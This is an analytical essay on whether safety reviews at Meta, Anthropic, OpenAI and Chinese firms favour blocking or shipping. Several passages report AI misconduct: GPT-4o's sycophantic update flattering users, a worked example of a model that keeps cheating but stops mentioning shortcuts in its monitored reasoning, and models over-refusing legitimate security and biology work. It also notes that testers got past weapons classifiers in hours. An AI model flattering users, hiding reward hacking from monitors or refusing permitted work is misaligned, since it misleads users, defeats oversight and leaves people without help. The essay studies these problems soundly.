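A better measure is what Meta calls precision, the share of removals that were correct. Meta first published worldwide figures in December 2025, reporting precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts them at about 91% and 92% by the middle of 2026. Nearly one removal in ten was still a mistake, which is close to the lower end of the estimate for December 2024. These two error rates may not cover the same kinds of removal, so the true improvement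 could be larger or smaller. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, reports that Meta counted at least 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, or more than half a million a day across both.

Meta's new threshold thus seems to have spared many harmless posts from removal and exposed users to somewhat more violent content. Whether that was a good trade depends on how much harm the extra violent content did and how much people valued the harmless posts, and Meta has published neither.

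### Evidence or a new source of blame?

Some of Meta's changes were to be expected from a company that had discovered a high error rate. If 10% to 20% of removals are wrong, it makes sense to audit the systems responsible and raise their thresholds. Even critics of the company accepted there was a problem. The digital rights group EFF (2025) welcomed Meta's admission that automated moderation had caused many kinds of mistakes, and pointed to a report that week that some of these mistakes had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content.

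However, the error rate does not explain Meta's new rules on immigration and gender, which changed what posts were allowed rather than how accurately the existing rules were applied. In a separate post, EFF criticized the company for applying its looser standard selectively, particularly for allowing more anti-LGBTQ+ speech. FIRE, a free-speech group, was more favorable and noted that the changes closely matched its own recommendations from the year before.

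The circumstances also suggest that politics played a part. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced the changes less than two weeks before Donald Trump returned to the presidency. In the announcement, *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, Zuckerberg (2025) accused governments and traditional media of pushing for more and more censorship. Tech Policy Press' *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations* quotes him as also saying that Meta could resist censorship abroad only with US government support.

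Meta also moved moderation teams from California to Texas. According to Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech*, this was meant to counter a perception of liberal bias, although the company had always had moderators in Texas and Zuckerberg set the policies. Moving the teams would do little to make removals more accurate, so it looks like one of Hood's presentational strategies.

Meta probably had good evidence for raising its thresholds, and a change in who was blaming it probably determined when it acted and which rules it relaxed. Governments and journalists had mostly blamed the company for harmful posts, which gave it reason to remove too much. It then had reason to remove less because an incoming government was likely to blame it for censorship.

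The new critics also changed what Meta measures. The company had long published removal counts and the prevalence of violating content, but it released worldwide precision figures only after wrongful removals had become a political issue. AI companies could publish similar error rates for their refusals, which would make the harmless requests they block as easy to see as the harmful ones they miss.

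## Do reviews and metrics inside AI companies favor blocking or shipping?

Meta publishes enough about its moderation for outsiders to estimate how often it makes mistakes. There is much less evidence about decisions inside AI companies. Most of it comes from a few insiders describing events they took part in, and some of it points toward blocking and some toward shipping. At Anthropic, a public promise drew effort toward the safeguards it named, perhaps away from duller work. At OpenAI and several organizations in China, pressure to launch outweighed the concerns of people who had tested the product.

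### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023 Holden Karnofsky and METR, an evaluation group, developed the idea of a responsible scaling policy (RSP), in which a company says in advance which safeguards it would need to safely train or release a model with a given dangerous ability. Anthropic adopted its first RSP that September. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require, which it called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

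Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025. The level required the company to make its models hard to jailbreak for help with chemical or biological weapons. It also required tighter security, because anyone who stole a model's weights, the files that hold what it learned in training, could run it without safeguards. Anthropic had said less about the levels above ASL-3, but people generally took them to require protection against hackers working for a government.

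On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced this system with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which has three main parts: recommendations for the whole industry, a Frontier Safety Roadmap and regular Risk Reports. The same day, Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic and had led the redesign, published a personal defense of it, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He argues that the old policy tried to do three jobs at once and that the new one separates them.

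| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that would keep risk low | Conditions for Anthropic to continue | Recommendations for every company |
| Assessment of risk | An argument that Anthropic meets a set standard | A report on the level of risk, whatever it is |
| Goals for staff | Whatever would make the risk low | Ambitious goals that staff think they can reach |
| If the company falls short | A pause | Embarrassment, annoyed leaders, worse performance reviews |

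The old promise had exceptions. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might if competitors made no similar commitments. METR's original proposal also let a cautious company carry on if others were racing ahead, as long as it openly admitted its work was no longer safe. But Karnofsky accepts that many people took the policy for a firm commitment to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

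### What the promise achieved

The original idea was meant to use what Power calls secondary risk. Karnofsky and METR expected that a company would work hard to meet a standard it had publicly set for itself, because missing it would be embarrassing.

At Anthropic this seems to have worked for jailbreaks. Karnofsky believes the company's models resist misuse for weapons better than they would have without something very much like the policy. Researchers prioritized a new kind of safety classifier largely because the policy required results. Many other people, most of them busy with other work, also had to help. Engineers built the classifiers into the systems that run Claude and tried to keep them cheap. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decided who should get an exemption, and worked with the partners that offer Claude on other platforms. Karnofsky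 thinks that without a public goal only some of them would have made the effort, and the protection would have been weak because so many things have to go right.

How much protection the company got is disputed. In the comments on Karnofsky's essay, one critic estimated that getting past the safeguards on any current model would take about ten hours of work. The critic's example involved sarin, a chemical weapon outside the scope of Anthropic's announcement about jailbreaks. One of the people behind the example replied that they had later got past the biological filters too, in about 40 hours, and that the problem was fixed after they reported it. Forty hours would discourage a casual troublemaker but not someone prepared to spend months on a weapon, although repeated attempts give the company more chances to notice.

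Karnofsky himself is unsure that the result justified the effort. He asks whether it is better for a model to be highly resistant to jailbreaks on a few subjects or fairly resistant on many. The policy gave staff a strong reason to pursue the first goal but little reason to consider whether the second was better.

Karnofsky's most direct evidence of a review process that favors blocking comes from the report Anthropic published when it activated ASL-3, which explained why the company believed it met the standard. Since then, when colleagues have considered exempting a customer from a classifier or changing how one works, people have often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. Karnofsky approves because this discourages changes that add risk but doesn't forbid them. But he mentions no matching duty to explain why a harmless request is still blocked.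 If there is none, staff who want to avoid extra writing will leave the filter as it is. Customer complaints create pressure to loosen the filter, but only for the customers the company hears from.

The policy may have diverted security effort from less visible work. Staff concentrated on a few measures to protect model weights, above all limiting how fast data can leave the company's systems. Weights are very large files, so a thief would need a long time to copy them at a limited speed. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable bet, but he worries that Anthropic underinvested in what he calls the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that make a company harder to attack in general. Those improvements are harder to describe in a public report than a limit on outgoing data, even if together they stop more attacks.

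This evidence is suggestive at best. Karnofsky gives no figures on spending and cites no attack that the neglected work would have stopped. He had also spent a year pressing for the change, so he had reason to dwell on the old policy's faults. Small fixes and limits on outgoing data both protect against intruders, so his example supports the idea that organizations neglect less visible work, but not the narrower idea that they prefer refusing users to helping them safely.

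### Pressure to find a model safe

The promise to pause also created pressure toward too little caution. If Anthropic had declared that a model had reached the next level, it would have had to stop or slow down alone, possibly for years. Karnofsky thought this could do extreme damage to the company and little good for the public, because competitors would carry on. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made any unreasonable judgments, but he is judging his own colleagues.

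The threshold formula from earlier suggests how strong this effect could be. Suppose a company expects to lose 100 units if it calls a dangerous model safe, and 50 if it calls a safe model dangerous and has to pause. It will then declare a danger only when it puts the chance above 33%. If the same finding led only to a frank public report, and the company expected to lose 2 units by issuing it, the threshold would be about 2%. The numbers are invented, but they show why a harsher rule can produce more reassuring assessments. The frank report, however, prevents harm only if someone acts on it.

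Ambiguous evidence makes the problem worse. Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from weapons was low. Nine months later, after much more work, including a randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects AI companies to face this kind of uncertainty for a long time. When an assessor can defend either verdict, the consequences of each are likely to influence the choice more.

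### Are flexible goals easier to evade?

Critics of the new policy worry that a company under commercial pressure will do less wherever the policy allows it. Karnofsky concedes that vague policies leave more room for motivated reasoning, and that nothing in the new text requires a Roadmap or a Risk Report to be good. He hopes that outsiders will compare the documents different companies publish and that this will embarrass the companies with the worst ones. But outsiders can compare only what companies write down, so this approach could again favor work that looks good in a published document.

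The first results fit that concern. Anthropic reported that by April 2026 it had achieved two of its Roadmap goals: launching a set of ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. A manager can easily confirm that staff have launched a project or finished a report, but neither makes anyone safer until someone uses the results. Anthropic did replace the first goal with more detailed goals for the projects themselves. It also gave outsiders more power through a revision that lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects part of the company's board, request external review of Risk Reports.

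Other critics care more about the broken promise. One commented on Karnofsky's essay that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times to hold the company to its thresholds. An employee replied that the old policy had stated very clearly when the company would pause, and that this was separate from whether the company might later change the policy. The critic compared this to a website that promises never to share private messages, then rewrites its privacy policy and shares them.

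In November 2026 the complaint reached a much larger audience. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The statement appeared the day before the company's shares began trading. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that it drew more than 1,000 signatories within a week. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*, one of the center's charges is that the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The center had warned in *AI Safety Newsletter #69* that looser commitments speed up AI development, and that faster development gives every company a reason to loosen its commitments further.

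The signatures are weak evidence about the policy. The signers, who included people who want AI built as fast as possible, endorsed a broad attack on Anthropic's ambitions rather than an analysis of its scaling policy. "Quietly" is also a poor description of the February change, which the company announced and Karnofsky defended at length. But the center's argument about looser commitments doesn't depend on the change being secret.

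Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, objects to the old policy as well as the new one. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she argues that Anthropic focused from the start on possible catastrophes and neglected the harm chatbots already do, for example through ordinary errors. If she is right, the policy drew attention away from less dramatic harms as well as less dramatic security work.

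Much of the disagreement is about how far to trust AI developers. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* contrasts two kinds. One shares the concerns of safety advocates but is in a hurry, and will choose the measures that reduce risk most for what it has to give up. The other acts because regulators, staff or the public demand it, and will choose whatever satisfies them. With the second kind, how easily outsiders can understand and verify a measure may matter more than how well it works. For example, outsiders might be able to demand either an easily checked safeguard that removes 30% of a risk, or one that removes 60% if the company makes a sincere effort and nothing otherwise. The second is the better demand only if the chance of a sincere effort is above 50%. Karnofsky thinks many people at Anthropic would make that effort and the company's critics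 disagree, so both sides may be reasoning correctly from different estimates.

Anthropic's actions since February offer a partial test. On November 30, 2026, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company held back products nine months after it gave up its promise to do so, which is hard to explain if flexibility leads only to laxity. But the decision came twelve days after the center's statement, so it may have been a response to criticism as well as to danger. A pause in general release also need not stop a company from developing stronger models or using them internally.

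### Testers whose managers wanted them to lose

A red team attacks its own organization's system to find out how it can fail, and a blue team defends it. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did this work on generative AI or worked closely with those who did. The interviewees included testers at technology companies, outside contractors, engineers who tested as a side duty, a product manager and several university researchers. Their average age was 26, and more than half had been red teaming for less than a year.

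Many of them met resistance. Eleven said that testing started only after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes started just before release. At that stage, fixing a serious flaw is expensive and delays the launch. On the fifth day of one exercise, a tester's boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team win to avoid trouble later. On another project, testers broke into a weather prediction system and found they could pause its sensors. The leaders were furious and ordered them to stop. Red teams also tended to be smaller and more junior than the teams they faced. One government project had six junior testers and seventeen senior engineers on the other side.

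The researchers use "inertia" for cases where testers find little because of how they work. Testers who knew how their colleagues had trained a model looked for weaknesses where those colleagues had already thought to look. One manager told a team to use its imagination and skip any attack documented online, assuming engineers would have fixed it. This instruction rewards novelty, and testers can miss an old attack that still works.

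Some organizations did only the minimum. An engineer at an e-commerce company said her company would not be the least compliant in AI safety but would "aim to be the second least". She reasoned that regulators punish only the worst offenders and that the safest company gives its customers a worse product. In the formula, a company that expects to escape punishment bears a very small share of the harm it lets through but hears every complaint about inconvenience.

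Companies often met the minimum by blocking. One outside expert received a list of four or five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and monitoring firms, and wrote prompts to see whether a chatbot would repeat any of them. At a social media company, four testers divided up a list of keywords and discussed nothing beyond it. A list of banned words is easy for a regulator to read and for a company to enforce. A company can therefore strongly favor visible blocking and still take too little care, because it ignores everything that isn't on the list. Such a company chooses the cheapest measure that will pass inspection over both better answers and tougher filters.

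Ren and colleagues cannot say how common any of this is, because they found participants partly through other participants, who may have referred colleagues with similar complaints. Testers may also overrate the problems they find, and the study includes little from the managers who overruled them. Government keyword lists are part of Chinese regulation and don't apply to American companies, but the pressure to launch on time is less likely to be unique to China.

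Companies in older industries have also combined paperwork with haste. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) recounts how business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on a new subsystem for its 737 MAX. Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence that it was safe. But the subsystem behaved differently in the 737 MAX, pilots did not know about the differences, and fatal accidents followed.

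### An update that users liked

OpenAI has described one launch decision in enough detail to show what its reviewers knew. On April 24, 2025, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem partly to a new training reward for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer to hear that they are right, and the new reward, together with other changes, weakened an older one that had limited flattery.

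Several kinds of review took place before the launch:

- Automated tests of the model's ability and behavior generally looked good.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Safety tests, which could stop a launch, dealt mostly with malicious users, along with some high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.
- Experienced staff talked with the model, and some of them said that it felt slightly off.

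None of the tests measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time and its researchers were studying related problems. The company had to weigh good metrics against a few people's unease, and it decided to release the model. By Sunday, three days after the release began, it could see that the model was misbehaving. Staff changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

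Here the visible measure favored shipping. Users can approve an answer they enjoy with one click. Harm from flattery is much harder to detect, because someone whose bad idea the model has praised may well give the answer a thumbs-up. Small trials are also likely to miss rare harm. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. If the update had seriously misled one user in 10,000, it would have misled 50,000 people in a week but only ten in a trial of 100,000, and those ten might have rated it highly.

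OpenAI calls the launch "the wrong call", but outcome bias may make the decision look worse than it was. The testers had not reported sycophancy. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and a company that held back every update with an odd tone would release few updates. The stronger criticism is that OpenAI knew about the risk of sycophancy and had no test that could show whether a tester's vague discomfort was a reason to wait.

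Afterwards the company promised to treat hallucination, deception and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is a matter of judgment and user trials look good. Like the English councils after the Baby P case, it became more cautious after the consequences of missing a problem became public. Its account of the sequence of events is credible, since few companies would invent a story in which they overrode their own experts. The company says less about its motives, and does not discuss whether competition or a deadline played a part.

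Some former insiders think competition is the main influence. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic, saying that both companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety, according to Fortune (2026). Two months earlier, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered a report critical of the industry. The French company Mistral replied that the report's approach penalized open models. Testimony like Coxon's is useful evidence of companies' general priorities, but it does not identify a decision that a less hurried company would have made differently.

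### Problems that leaders can see

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about the risks of advanced AI, applies the idea of legibility to safety problems. He calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, which makes them unlikely to deploy a system while the problem remains unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure or falls in a common blind spot, so they are likely to deploy the system anyway.

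Dai argues that if leaders are waiting only for the legible problems to be solved, then solving them brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the rest. Suppose researchers need until 2032 to stop anyone from jailbreaking a powerful system, and until 2034 to solve a subtler problem. If leaders deploy the system as soon as nobody can jailbreak it, the world is exposed to the subtler problem for two years. If extra effort solves jailbreaks by 2029, the exposure lasts five years. Dai therefore thinks that work on highly legible problems can have little value or even do harm, and that making an obscure problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

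The argument depends on leaders waiting, and many readers have objected that they do not. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. If leaders in the example were going to deploy in 2029 regardless, solving jailbreaks by then would remove one of the two problems without losing any time. Karnofsky's view supports the objection, since he does not believe any leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. The company's November pause suggests that leaders do sometimes wait, at least for a while.

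Another objection is that researchers may need to solve the legible problems first. In a version that Dai attributes to Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, making today's models behave well may teach researchers what they need to know to control much more capable ones. Dai accepts that this is possible, but asks whether it would be better to work on some even less visible problem.

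The GPT-4o update gives some support to Dai's practical advice. OpenAI's researchers were familiar with sycophancy, but the launch review did not cover it, so it was close to illegible to the people deciding whether to launch. Adding a test for sycophancy would probably have done more good than further improving the tests for malicious use, which could already stop a launch.

Fixing the visible part of a problem can also hide the rest. Some AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of cheating. Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 40 of every 100 tasks and its reasoning mentions 30 of them. Its developer then trains it with a penalty for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning. Afterwards the model still takes 40 shortcuts but mentions only 10, so the number of unmentioned shortcuts has tripled from 10 to 30.

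The model would be cheating as often as before, and the cheating would be harder to catch, but a manager who saw only the count of openly discussed shortcuts would conclude that it cheated a third as often. Similarly, a company that punished staff for reporting problems could expect fewer reports even if problems were just as common.

### When caution wins and when launches win

In these few cases, how much a block hurts the business seems to matter a great deal. A classifier for biological weapons inconveniences a small share of customers, and the company can cite it when regulators ask what it has done. Stopping a launch can hurt the business far more and gives competitors a chance to get ahead. The same company may therefore be too strict about individual requests and too lenient about whole products. Anthropic's November pause is an exception, so harm to the business does not fully explain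 these decisions.

Companies are also more likely to choose caution when someone has named the harm in advance and a test for it can stop a release. Anthropic's policy set up such a test for weapons, and OpenAI's launch review had one for malicious use. Without one, companies fall back on user ratings and launch dates, as happened with sycophancy. The test also has to come early enough that fixing the flaws it finds is still affordable. The Chinese testers often found flaws so late that the only choices left were an expensive redesign or a product that everyone hoped was good enough.

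Reviews can favor either blocking or shipping, depending on who has to justify their position. Once Anthropic had a filter in place, staff who wanted to loosen it had to justify the change, while at OpenAI the people with doubts had to justify a delay. Tetlock and Boettger's drug experiment would suggest that reviewers are wary of approving anything new, but a company that updates its product every few weeks may come to regard the next release as the status quo. Its reviewers would then hesitate to stop a launch for the same reason they hesitate to remove a filter.

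## How much harmless use do AI systems block, and who pays?

Staff deciding whether to loosen a filter can usually see how many requests it blocked, but not how many of those were harmless. Researchers have been measuring over-refusal, which is when an AI system refuses requests it should have answered, since at least 2023. AI models themselves now seem to make this mistake rarely, but the classifiers that companies place around their strongest models make it more often, especially in biology and computer security.

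### How researchers measure over-refusal

A safety test that contains only harmful requests rewards only refusal. A program that replied "I can't help with that" to every message would score 100%. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones would beat one that refuses 97% and 1%, even though it refuses twenty times as many harmless requests. If managers judged a safety team by this score, making the model refuse more could only help the team.

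Safety tests can measure overblocking by including harmless requests that sound dangerous and counting how many the model refuses. Paul Röttger and colleagues did this in 2023 with XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts, such as a question about how to "kill," or stop, a Python program. They added 200 unsafe prompts so that a model could not do well by answering everything. Meta's Llama 2, with its original safety instructions, refused 38% of the safe prompts outright.

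OR-Bench, which Justin Cui and colleagues published in 2024, was much larger, with about 80,000 prompts. They had an AI model rewrite toxic requests into borderline but safe ones, and used three other models to filter out any that were still harmful. My Weird Prompts' *When Your AI Says No to Everything* reports that Anthropic's Claude 2.1 refused 73% of the prompts. The models that rejected the most toxic prompts also tended to reject the most safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. That correlation reflects the models available by 2024, and later models have done better on both measures at once.

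Both tests are now mostly of historical interest. Companies now use their own sets of prompts, and the better reports show results for harmful and harmless requests side by side.

### What companies reported in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model released in September, compares five models on requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages. The harmless requests among them cover sensitive subjects but are appropriate to answer. Developers can use the model without added instructions, while Anthropic's own app, Claude.ai, adds standing safety instructions.

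| Model | Safe replies to harmful requests, no instructions | Refusals of harmless requests, no instructions | Safe replies to harmful requests, app | Refusals of harmless requests, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 0% | 99.53% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 0.09% | 98.54% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 0.59% | 99.20% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 0.01% | 99.54% | 0.59% |
| Mythos 5 | 97.09% | 0.03% | not in the app | not in the app |

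These rates are evidence against the claim that safety teams inevitably push models to refuse too much. Anthropic's prompts may be easier than OR-Bench's, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but better models probably also explain part of the drop from 73% to less than 2%. In the app, Fable 5.1 also did better than Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 on both measures, so a company can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other.

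There is still a trade-off within a single model. The app's instructions made Fable 5.1 safer but raised its refusals of harmless requests from zero to 0.34%. If one sensitive request in 1,000 were harmful, the instructions would prevent about 49 harmful answers in every million requests and cause about 3,400 needless refusals. That is roughly 70 needless refusals for each harmful answer prevented, which seems justified for preventing violence but not for preventing rudeness.

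OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests or to add excessive or judgmental warnings. The comparison is shown in a chart, with no refusal rates in the text, so it is hard to compare with Anthropic's. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists a reduction in unnecessary refusals among the launch's main safety points, which a company that cared only about visible blocking would have little reason to do.

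Both companies ran these tests without the classifiers that protect the finished product, so their figures leave out users whose harmless questions set off a classifier.

### Giving credit for partial help

When Anthropic tested harmful requests without the app's instructions, Fable 5.1 gave safe replies almost two percentage points less often than Opus 5, mostly because of questions about illegal drugs. In one test, it refused to name a dose for an injection, then explained how to make injecting safer. Anthropic's graders marked replies like this as failures because of the practical detail, even though many of the replies actively discouraged drug use.

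Advice on safer injection is a standard example of harm reduction in public health, but here Anthropic's own metric counted it as harm. Anthropic says it deliberately grades strictly to find a wider range of possible failures, and it released the model despite the lower score. But it also says the app's instructions substantially reduce the pattern, which may leave a person who is going to inject anyway worse off.

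OpenAI had moved in the other direction in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Instead of teaching the model to refuse requests that seemed harmful, the company used "safe completions", the method that Yuan and colleagues tested, which multiplies a reply's helpfulness by its safety. Some invented scores for a question about a dangerous virus show what difference this makes:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
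|---|---|---|---|
| Full laboratory instructions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| General explanation without the instructions | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

Under refusal training, a developer who considered the question harmful would have rewarded the refusal and penalized the general explanation. Judging by Yuan and colleagues' results, OpenAI was able to reward partial help without accepting more harm on average.

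This is good evidence that a company can include less visible forms of help in a metric it tries to maximize. It is weaker evidence about how the company rewards its staff, since a model's training reward doesn't measure staff performance. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to change, because needless refusals annoy customers.

Even under the new approach, a model that refused everything would score very well on safety. GPT-6 Astra's main safety score is its "safe completion rate", the share of replies that do not break OpenAI's policies, and a bare refusal breaks none. OpenAI avoids rewarding blanket refusal by also measuring how helpful the model is on legitimate requests.

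### Why accurate classifiers mostly block harmless requests

Harmful requests are so rare that even a small error rate produces many needless blocks. Suppose ten in a million requests are harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of the harmful ones but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. For every million requests, it will block about ten harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one block in 1,000 will be correct.

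A manager who looked only at the number of blocks might wrongly conclude that the classifier had stopped 10,000 attacks. If the classifier also caught the last 1% of harmful requests, it would stop only one more request in every ten million. The false positive rate matters far more, and it would have to fall from 1% to about 0.001% for half of the blocks to be correct.

Whether the company should keep the classifier on depends on the harm it prevents. If each needless block does $1 of damage, the company imposes a cost of about $1,000 for each harmful request it stops. That cost would be easy to justify if the classifier protected against a biological weapon, but hard to justify if it only prevented insults.

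A second check can also remove most of the needless blocks. Anthropic screens all of Fable 5.1's traffic for cyberattacks with a simple detector that monitors the model's internal activity, then passes anything suspicious to a more capable classifier. Suppose the second classifier in the example clears 98% of the harmless requests that reach it and stops 99% of the harmful ones. Needless blocks then fall from 10,000 to 200, and the system still stops 9.8 of the ten harmful requests on average. The gain is smaller if both stages tend to make the same mistakes.

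Anthropic deliberately accepts some of these mistakes. Fable 5.1 is better at cyberattacks than the company's earlier models, so Anthropic gave its classifier a wider safety margin, which is the range of probably harmless requests that a classifier is set to block. The classifier caught all the harmful examples in Anthropic's test. It blocked significantly less defensive programming work than Fable 5's classifier, but more than the classifiers on Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.

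A user may not notice such a block. On most of Anthropic's products, when a request sets off the classifier, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. This is better than a refusal for someone with a simple question, but it is a loss for someone who needs the stronger model, and a count of refusals would not include that loss.

### Students defending their networks

Computer security is especially hard to filter because defenders and attackers ask the same questions. Someone cleaning up after a break-in needs to know how the intruder's software survives a restart, and so does someone writing that software. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined how often AI models refuse to help defenders, using 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live computer systems against professional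 attackers.

| Conversations | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| With Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| With GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| With Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% |
| About system hardening (making a computer harder to attack) | 43.8% |
| About malware analysis | 34.3% |
| About vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| About incident response | 18.9% |
| About log analysis | 0% |

Models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other prompts. They also refused more often when students said they had permission, for example by mentioning the competition (21.8%, compared with 11.6% without such a statement).

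The overall refusal rate of 12.2% is probably an overestimate. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) describes the 12.2% as outright refusals, but the study's figure also includes polite deflections and answers too vague to use. The researchers identified refusals with software that searched for set phrases, including "could be used for" and "potentially malicious". A helpful reply that warned a student about a potentially malicious file would count as a refusal. When three of the researchers checked 200 replies by hand, they judged 35% to be refusals, while the software had flagged 50%. If the software overcounted by the same proportion throughout, the overall rate would be about 8.5%.

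Campbell and colleagues treat their rates as upper limits and consider the patterns reliable. But answers about malware and attacks are the most likely to include warnings about malicious files, so the software's errors may also exaggerate the effect of security vocabulary.

Some of the most striking results depend on very few prompts. The published percentages imply that only about 118 prompts contained one of the eleven attack words on the researchers' list, and that about ten of those also mentioned permission. Models refused 50% of those ten, or about five prompts, which was the highest rate for any combination. The percentages also imply that seven out of eight refusals involved none of the listed words. This fits the study's finding that a prompt's general meaning predicted refusals much better than the listed words and statements of permission did. The models seem to have refused prompts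 because they broadly resembled attacks.

To test the effect of stating permission, the researchers had an AI model rewrite prompts to remove any mention of it, and refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. In one case, a student asked Llama for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, to train a team for a competition. Llama refused, then agreed to a rewritten request that left out the team but was no safer. Part of the fall could be chance, because a model that refuses a request once may answer it on another try, and the researchers do not report sending the original prompts again.

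A user's claim to have permission can be a reasonable ground for suspicion. If 10% of attackers make that claim and only 2% of innocent users do, the claim multiplies the odds of an attack by five. The model also cannot check whether the claim is true. The students' requests counted as legitimate because of where the researchers had collected them, which the models could not know. A fair reviewer with the same information might also have refused some of them.

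All three models date from 2024, so the results do not transfer directly to current ones. Anthropic reports that the model behind Fable 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of permission it cannot verify, and considers this a weakness. Fable 5.1 lets any user look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have. Its classifier blocks the same search in compiled programs, because attackers often have only the compiled version. This rule is more sensible than blocking requests because they generally resemble an attack, but it still stops defenders who have to examine a program without its source code.

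Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the company kept strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, but that organizations doing beneficial work can apply for a version with looser safeguards. The problem Campbell and colleagues described has therefore moved from the model's own judgment to the classifier around it, and their study cannot show how common it is there.

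### What users lose

Most needless refusals are a minor inconvenience. If a system won't explain how to kill a Python process, the user can rephrase the question or search the web. Refusals are more disruptive when the system stops partway through a long task. LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, tested Fable 5.1 on biological data analysis and found that the model's safeguards still stopped many harmless tasks. On most of LatchBio's benchmarks, more than half of the refusals came after the model had started work, typically after it had run four commands. LatchBio recommends turning on a fallback model so that users do not lose their progress.

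Safeguards can also disrupt work outside the area they are meant to cover. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software blog, points to a gap between Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. According to paddo, Anthropic attributed the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that had interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

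### What defenders lose

When an AI system refuses to help a defender, people who never used the system can also be harmed. If a hospital's security staff cannot get help during an attack, its patients may suffer. Campbell and colleagues add that an automated defender may be unable to rephrase a refused request, and could leave the system it protects exposed while reporting that the job is done.

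Rare losses of this kind could outweigh the everyday inconvenience. In the earlier example, 10,000 needless blocks at $1 each cost $10,000. If one of those blocks led to a break-in that did $1 million of damage, the total would be about 100 times as high, and each harmful request stopped would cost about $100,000 instead of $1,000. No one has shown that this happens. Campbell and colleagues describe comparing each student team's refusal rate with its competition score, which might have shown whether refusals hurt the defense, but they do not report the result.

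They also argue that refusals help attackers, who can use models without safeguards while defenders at respectable organizations cannot. How much this matters depends on how much stronger the restricted model is than the unrestricted ones. In a test on a version of the Firefox browser without some of its usual protections, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 produced a working attack in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Opus 5. An attacker who has to use a weaker model may therefore succeed much less often. But if an unrestricted model of similar strength is available, the block mainly inconveniences defenders.

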